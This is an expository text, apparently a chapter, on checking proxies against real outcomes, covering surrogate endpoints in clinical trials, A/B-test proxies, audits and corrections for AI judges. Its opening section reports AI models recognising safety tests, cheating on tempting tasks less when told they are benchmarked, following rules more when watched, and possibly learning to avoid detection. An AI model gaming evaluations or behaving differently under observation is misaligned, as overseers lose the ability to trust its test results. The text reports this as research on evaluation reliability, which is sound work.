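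All six models respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points, although one might expect models to behave better when they recognise a test. Many had apparently misread the test's purpose. Models succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8 per cent of the time when they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the test material, perhaps because they treated the warning as one of those instructions.

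The wrong guess may not have caused the failures, since the cases that led to it may have been harder in other ways. Hsu and Arnesen also say they could match the test cases with real ones only roughly, and that six models are too few for firm conclusions. But anyone using this test to predict how the models behave in real use would have expected them to ignore warnings more often than they did.

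Other tests make models look better than they are. peralice added a sentence to one of the tempting tasks, telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. Fable 5.2 still exploited a weakness in the scoring of an ordinary programming task. peralice suggests that the model's real improvement may be mostly in tasks that look like deliberate traps, but calls the results very tentative after only a couple of days' work.

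More AI models appear to be recognising when they are being tested. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost never recognising evaluations to nearly matching American ones within a few months. Neo Research found this in models including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI has also found that its newer models recognise tests more easily than older ones, so a new model may recognise a test as artificial even if its predecessor did not.

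Models can also respond to being watched, whether or not they think they are being tested. Fadelli's *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* describes an experiment that gave ten mostly older models everyday dilemmas and a rule to follow. The models followed the rule more often when told that someone might monitor their answers, by about 5 to 50 percentage points depending on the model. The effect also varied with the value, such as sympathy, that a model had to set aside to follow the rule.

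Each way of checking has a limitation. Counting mentions of a test misses any model that recognises the test without saying so. Telling a model that it is being tested shows how it responds to that statement, but the model may already have suspected a test without being told. If so, the difference between its behaviour with and without the statement will understate the effect of being tested. Records of real use avoid both problems, but they contain few of the rare and dangerous situations that are often the reason for running a safety test.

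Outsiders rarely have such records. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it could read the model's full reasoning and found that the model often reasoned about the evaluation itself. The model misbehaved fairly openly, which reassured METR because it suggested that OpenAI would notice worse behaviour. METR said it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might only have learned to avoid detection. It added that ruling this out would require deep access to a company's internal systems.

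## Checking a proxy against the real outcome

A proxy can pass every check before use and still mislead an experimenter later, because the candidates change while the proxy stays the same. Experimenters can check for this directly by measuring the intended outcome for some candidates. This is usually slow or expensive, so they often rely on a known correlation between the proxy and the outcome instead.

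### Why correlation is not enough

A treatment, such as a drug or a change to a website, can be positively correlated with a proxy that is positively correlated with the outcome, and still be negatively correlated with the outcome itself. For example, if the first two correlations are both 0.6, the correlation between the treatment and the outcome could be as low as −0.28.

Let *a* be the correlation between treatment and proxy, and *b* the correlation between proxy and outcome. The correlation *r* between treatment and outcome can then lie anywhere in the range

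*ab* − √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)) ≤ *r* ≤ *ab* + √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²))

With *a* = *b* = 0.6, *ab* is 0.36 and the square root is 0.64, so *r* can be anything from −0.28 to 1.

The blog post *When is correlation transitive* proves this by splitting the treatment and the outcome into a part that follows the proxy and a part unrelated to it. If all three quantities have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, then

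treatment = *a* × proxy + √(1 − *a*²) × *H*

outcome = *b* × proxy + √(1 − *b*²) × *K*

Here *H* is whatever varies with the treatment but not with the proxy, such as a side effect, and *K* is everything else that affects the outcome. Multiplying the two lines and averaging gives *r* = *ab* + √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)) × corr(*H*, *K*). Whatever the two known correlations are, corr(*H*, *K*) can be anything from −1 to 1.

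The treatment and the outcome are certain to be positively correlated only if *a*² + *b*² is more than 1. If *a* and *b* are equal, both must be above about 0.71. The same post shows that *r* averages *ab*, or 0.36 in this example, if every arrangement consistent with *a* and *b* is equally likely. That average is somewhat reassuring for someone who tries one treatment chosen for other reasons, but less so for someone who searches thousands of treatments for the highest proxy score, because the search may favour treatments with an unusual *H*.

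### The CAST trial

Patients who have irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors hoped that suppressing the irregular beats with drugs would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this. The researchers enrolled only patients whose irregular beats a drug could suppress, then randomly assigned each one to the drug or a placebo. Every patient in the trial had therefore already improved on the proxy, the number of irregular beats, while taking a drug.

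According to Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991), 63 of the 755 patients who took encainide or flecainide (8.3 per cent) had died after an average of ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo (3.5 per cent). That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. Disturbed heart rhythms, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo. Other heart problems killed 17 patients on the drugs and 5 on placebo, and other causes killed 3 on the drugs and 5 on placebo.

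Non-fatal events, such as further heart attacks, were about equally common in both groups, so counting only those would also have missed the harm. The researchers stopped using the two drugs because of the deaths but could not explain how the drugs caused them.

*Surrogate measures and consistent surrogates* (VanderWeele, 2013) describes the general pattern, known as the surrogate paradox after the usual medical word for a proxy. A treatment can improve a surrogate that has a strong positive correlation with the outcome, yet make the outcome worse.

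A treatment can raise a proxy score and still worsen health, even when the two are perfectly correlated between patients. Suppose that health equals the proxy score in untreated patients, and equals the proxy score minus 3 in treated ones. The correlation is 1 within each group, but if the treatment raises the proxy by 2 points, it changes health by 2 − 3 = −1.

### Prentice's criterion

A stricter standard than correlation came from the statistician Ross Prentice. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed calling something a surrogate only if a test for an effect on it is also a valid test for an effect on the true outcome. His main condition, in simplified form, is

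P(outcome | proxy, treatment) = P(outcome | proxy)

A proxy must help predict the outcome and account for the treatment's whole effect on it. Once we know how a patient's proxy has changed, knowing which treatment the patient received should not improve the prediction. Irregular heartbeats failed this standard in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). If they had accounted for the drugs' whole effect on deaths, the patients whose irregular heartbeats the drugs suppressed should have died less often, but they did not.

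Whether a proxy meets the condition depends on the treatments researchers want to compare. Prentice thought blood pressure might stand in for heart disease when comparing blood-pressure drugs, but probably not when comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. Similarly, records of how much people smoke might serve to compare educational programmes meant to prevent lung cancer, but they would be useless for testing a pill that prevents it without changing how much people smoke.

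The condition is hard to meet even when the proxy is close to the outcome. Prentice discussed trials of breast-cancer screening that would count diagnoses of advanced cancer instead of waiting for deaths. The definition of "advanced" has to be broad enough that women without such a diagnosis have almost no risk of dying from breast cancer. But it must also be narrow enough that screened and unscreened women with the diagnosis are equally likely to die. Broadening the definition makes the second requirement harder to meet, because it adds cancers that screening may have caught at a more treatable stage.

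*Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, a set of reporting guidelines, calls the criteria conceptually important but of limited practical use. To check them, researchers need a trial that measured the true outcome, and a single trial is usually too small. If a trial of 1,000 patients finds no remaining link between treatment and death after accounting for the proxy, there may be no link, or the trial may have been too small to detect it.

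A proxy can also pass the test without carrying the treatment's effect. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* explains that the criteria do not account for common causes of the proxy and the outcome. For example, a badly damaged heart might cause both irregular beats and death, and suppressing the irregular beats would not repair the heart.

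### Comparing effects across many trials

Because one trial is rarely enough, Buyse and other statisticians turned to data from many, as *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints* describes. This is *trial-level validation*. For each randomised trial, researchers estimate the treatment's effect on the proxy and its effect on the outcome, then fit a line through the pairs:

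effect on outcome = *c* + *d* × effect on proxy + error

Each point on the graph is now a whole trial instead of a patient. A tight fit means treatments that moved the proxy more also moved the outcome more, which is what someone choosing between treatments needs to know. In the earlier example, where the proxy and the outcome correlated perfectly across patients, this comparison would have revealed the problem once it included trials of the harmful treatment.

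The scatter around the line also determines how large an effect on the proxy has to be to reliably predict a benefit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each point by which a drug lowers blood pressure goes with 2 per cent fewer strokes, and that individual trials scatter around this line with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. For a new drug that lowers blood pressure by 3 points, researchers would predict 6 per cent fewer strokes, give or take about 8 percentage points, so the drug might increase strokes. The predicted range would include only benefits if the drug lowered blood pressure by more than 4 points.

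The line describes only the treatments in the trials that produced it. A drug that works in a new way may have a side effect that none of the earlier drugs had, and data on the earlier drugs can't reveal it.

### Proxies in online experiments

Internet companies have a similar problem but far more trials. In an *A/B test*, a company shows a changed version of its product to randomly chosen users and compares them with users who see the old one. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and 4 universities. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 experiments a year. Most experiments last between three days and three months, but the companies want to know whether people will still use the product much later.

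One solution is to combine several early results into a single prediction of the final outcome, called a *surrogate index*. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) uses an experiment to measure the treatment's effect on the early results, and older records to estimate how those results relate to the final outcome.

For example, suppose that smaller classes raise pupils' mathematics scores by 4 points and their reading scores by 2. In older records, each extra point in mathematics goes with a rise of 0.5 percentage points in the chance of finishing school, and each extra point in reading with a rise of 1. The predicted effect of smaller classes is

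4 × 0.5 + 2 × 1 = 4 percentage points

This is right only if the entire effect of class size passes through the two scores (Prentice's condition again) and scores predict graduation in the experiment as they did in the older records. Small classes might also teach persistence or good behaviour, which the tests would not fully capture. Neither dataset is enough to detect such an effect, because the experiment lacks data on graduation and the older records do not show who received the treatment.

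Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme that ran in four parts of California. They hid Riverside's long-term results and predicted them using records from the other three. Six quarters of data on employment, earnings and welfare payments gave an estimate close to the real effect over nine years. The estimate's standard error was 35 per cent smaller than with nine years of direct measurement, equivalent to having 2.4 times as many participants.

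*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) reports another success. From the second month onward, the researchers could not distinguish a surrogate index's estimates from those based on 18 months of actual revenue. By contrast, a policy chosen to raise revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably outperform the company's existing policy.

Predictions from older records are riskier when a third factor improves both the proxy and the outcome. For example, people with more free time use a website more this week and are also more likely to use it next year, but a change that makes everyone click more this week does not give them more free time. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that such hidden causes make the predicted long-term effects too large, and that a change can even raise early use while lowering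 long-term use. In a 21-month advertising experiment at the internet radio service Pandora, cited by Sigerson and colleagues, methods based on ordinary records sometimes got the direction of the effect wrong.

The margins of error around such predictions are also often too narrow, because they account only for noise in the data and not for mistaken assumptions. The experts therefore preferred to learn from past experiments whenever a company has enough of them.

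### Choosing a proxy from past experiments

Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, did this with 307 A/B tests of a recommendation system. They judged a proxy by how well its measured effect in an experiment correlates with the true long-term effect:

quality = corr(true effect on proxy, true effect on outcome) / √(1 + *N*)

where *N* is the variance of the experiment's noise divided by the variance of the proxy's true effects from one experiment to the next. A proxy can therefore be poor because it tracks the wrong thing, or because it is too noisy to read.

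The best proxy depends on the size of the experiment. Suppose that proxy A has a true correlation of 0.8 with the outcome but is noisy, with *N* = 15, while proxy B has a correlation of only 0.4 but *N* = 1. A's quality is 0.20 and B's is 0.28, so B is better. With 100 times as many users, *N* falls to 0.15 for A and 0.01 for B. A's quality is then 0.75 and B's is 0.40, so A is much better. Tripuraneni and colleagues therefore combined three proxies with weights that changed with the number of users.

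They tested the combination on experiments they had not used to choose the weights. In the table, sensitivity is the share of experiments in which a proxy gave a statistically significant result. The proxy score goes up for significant results that agree with the long-term measure and down for those that contradict it. The maximum in every column is 1.

| Proxy | Sensitivity | Proxy score | Quality |
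|---|---|---|---|
| New combination | 0.181 | 0.666 | 0.302 |
| Combination by an earlier method | 0.182 | 0.611 | 0.279 |
| Single proxy 1 | 0.062 | 0.611 | 0.174 |
| Single proxy 2 | 0.368 | 0.222 | 0.258 |
| Single proxy 3 | 0.166 | 0.104 | 0.030 |

The third proxy had seemed reasonable to specialists but turned out to be almost worthless. The new combination had the highest quality, 0.302, but this is still low and only slightly above the earlier method's score. Under the study's assumptions, a proxy of quality ρ has the same sign as the true long-term effect with probability ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π. For ρ = 0.302 that is about 60 per cent, not much better than a coin toss. The proxy gets the sign right more often when a company acts only on large, clear results.

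Researchers who simply correlate the measured effects from past experiments will often think a proxy is better than it is. Both effects come from the same users, so if chance puts unusually keen people in the treated group, the proxy and the outcome both rise. Tripuraneni and colleagues illustrate this with 1,500 simulated experiments in which the true effects had a correlation of 0.2 and the noise, with twice the variance, had a correlation of 0.7. The measured effects would then have a correlation of

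(0.2 + 2 × 0.7) / (1 + 2) ≈ 0.53

One remedy is to split each experiment's users randomly into two halves and measure the effect on the proxy in one half and on the outcome in the other, so that the random errors in the two estimates are independent.

### When proxies reverse

Most of the experts at the workshop did not think reversals were a common problem. Their simplest proxy is an early reading of the long-term measure, and they found it hard to improve on. In 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95 per cent of the time. But two months is short, and there is little systematic public evidence on longer periods.

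In the known cases where a short-term result later reversed, the change tended to affect the quality of what people saw. For a random group of users, Facebook removed some of the rules that kept clickbait and other low-quality posts out of their feeds. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. YouTube instead showed fewer videos that it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Viewing was down 0.5 per cent after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in the comparison group.

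A proxy can also fail because people start aiming at it, which is another example of Goodhart's law. One participant described a company that finds in its past experiments that users who are active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60. If the company then sends everyone a notification every seven days, it will raise activity on day 7 without giving anyone a reason to stay. Sigerson and colleagues add that a proxy learned from experiments on notifications may be misleading in experiments on ranking, and that proxies go out of date as the experiments change.

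### Auditing a proxy in use

An experimenter who relies on a proxy for months can check it regularly with the following procedure.

1. Write down what counts as success on the intended outcome, and who will judge it. The judges should not see the proxy scores.
2. Judge a random sample of all the candidates, to learn how the proxy does in general.
3. Judge a sample of the top scorers too, since those are the ones that the experimenter will use or breed from.
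4. Repeat both steps as selection continues, with new samples each time.
5. Decide before the first audit which results would retire the proxy.

Repeating the audit matters because selection changes the candidates. When researchers chose answers with a small reward model, quality rose at first and fell later, so an early audit would have found nothing wrong.

The two samples need separate treatment in the sums. Suppose there are 1,000 candidates. Judges examine all of the top 50 and find 20 good ones (40 per cent), then examine 50 chosen at random from the other 950 and find 40 good ones (80 per cent). Pooling the samples would give 60 per cent. But the top scorers are only a twentieth of the candidates, so the overall rate is

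0.05 × 40 + 0.95 × 80 = 78 per cent

The overall rate looks healthy, but a user who receives only top scorers gets a bad one more often than not.

The rule for retiring a proxy has to allow for chance. Suppose an experimenter will drop the proxy if fewer than 70 of the 100 top scorers in an audit are good. If the true rate is 80 per cent, the experimenter will drop it by bad luck in less than 1 per cent of audits, and if the true rate has fallen to 60 per cent, they will drop it in about 97 per cent. The rule cannot reliably distinguish a true rate of 72 per cent from one of 68. An experimenter who sets the limit only after seeing a disappointing 68 can easily justify setting it at 65 and keeping the proxy.

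An audit can also find no failures even when some exist. If a share *p* of candidates are failures, the chance of finding none in *n* random ones is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. If judges examine 100 random candidates and find no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. To lower that limit to 0.1 per cent, they would have to examine about 3,000 candidates without finding one.

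An exploit rate of three per cent may be acceptable for a tool that handles each case once, but it is not reassuring for a search over 100,000 candidates, because 3,000 of them could be exploits and the search will tend to rank those at the top.

### Correcting a score with a small audit

An audit can correct the proxy's figure as well as test it. Suppose that a language model acts as a judge and passes 80 per cent of 10,000 answers. People then examine 200 more answers drawn at random from the same source. The AI judge passes 78 per cent of these, but people approve only 50 per cent. The judge was 28 points too generous on the audited answers, so the corrected rate for all the answers is

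80 − (78 − 50) = 52 per cent

This method is called *prediction-powered inference*. The result is 52 instead of 50 because the judge rated the audited answers slightly lower than the rest, which suggests that they were slightly worse than average.

How much the judge helps depends on how often it agrees with people. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the variance of the corrected rate, which we can write as

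*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (*e* − *g*²)/*m*

Here *p* is the judge's pass rate, *n* the number of answers only the judge scored, *m* the number people examined, *e* the share on which the judge and people disagree, and *g* the average gap between their verdicts. If all the disagreements in the example are answers the judge wrongly passed, *e* and *g* are both 0.28, and the standard error is 3.2 percentage points. The 200 human verdicts alone would give a standard error of 3.5 points, so the 10,000 AI verdicts add very little precision.

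A more accurate judge would help much more. If it disagreed with people on only 5 per cent of answers, wrongly passing 4 per cent and wrongly failing 1 per cent, the standard error would fall to 1.6 points. Without the judge, people would have to examine more than 900 answers to do as well. But if the judge wrongly passed 20 per cent and wrongly failed another 20 per cent, the standard error would rise to 4.5 points, worse than ignoring the judge, although its errors would cancel on average. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) likewise finds that a corrected AI judge beats human-only evaluation when the judge is accurate enough.

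Researchers have begun to apply this method to working products. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) uses it to evaluate systems that rank documents, such as search engines, by subtracting the LLM judge's bias rather than trying to build an unbiased judge. People label single documents as relevant or not, but the metric is the share of relevant documents among the first few results of a search, so the researchers adapted the method to connect the two. They tested their version on a public benchmark and in an A/B test of a live product.

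The correction applies to the average, so it shows that about 28 of every 100 answers passed when they should not have, but does not identify them. A developer who trains a model on the judge's verdicts will therefore still reward the wrong answers. That training will probably widen the gap beyond 28 points, because the model learns to write what the judge passes, so each new version of the model needs its own audit.

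*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* offers a related correction that can stay accurate when the audited answers differ from the rest, but it needs an assumption about the judge, for example that it passes the same share of bad answers in both groups. That assumption is reasonable if one group just has harder questions, but not if a model was trained against the judge after one group was collected and before the other.

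### Slow outcomes and unreliable judges

Some outcomes take too long to audit regularly. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that there is no substitute for a well-run long-term experiment, but that even a few are immensely valuable. A company can keep a small random group of users on the old version for a year and rely on proxies for other changes. The results show whether the proxies correctly predicted the long-term effect of the change being tested. The same approach could work for changes to a chatbot's model or standing instructions.

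Long experiments are an imperfect check on a proxy. Companies quickly end tests that are going badly, so most long-term evidence concerns changes that looked good or harmless at the start, which leaves little evidence of how well the proxy predicts harm. A company may also keep altering the product during the experiment, so the final difference reflects a series of changes and may be a poor measure of the first one's effect.

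Other outcomes depend on the opinion of judges who make mistakes. If judges wrongly reject a share *f* of the good candidates and wrongly accept a share *h* of the bad ones, they will approve

*A* = *t*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *t*)*h*

where *t* is the true share of good candidates. Suppose that 98 per cent are good and the judges are wrong 10 per cent of the time in either direction. They will approve 88.4 per cent, so a failure rate of 2 per cent will look like 11.6 per cent. An experimenter who knows the error rates can recover the truth:

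*t* = (*A* − *h*) / (1 − *f* − *h*) = (0.884 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 0.98

The experimenter can estimate *f* and *h* by mixing in candidates of known quality, much as METR gave maintainers patches that their projects had already merged. The estimates need to be precise when failures are rare. If the experimenter believed that the judges were wrong 11 per cent of the time instead of 10, the same calculation would give a failure rate of 0.8 per cent, less than half the true figure.

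The rule of three also gives too low an upper limit on the failure rate when judges miss failures. If they notice only half of all failures, a system with no reported failures in 100 candidates could still have a true failure rate of up to about 6 per cent.

These corrections assume the experimenter can find candidates whose quality is known. They do not help if the judges share the proxy's bias, for example if they enjoy flattery as much as the people whose choices trained a reward model. The experimenter then needs a different kind of evidence, such as whether people who followed a chatbot's advice were glad they did a year later.
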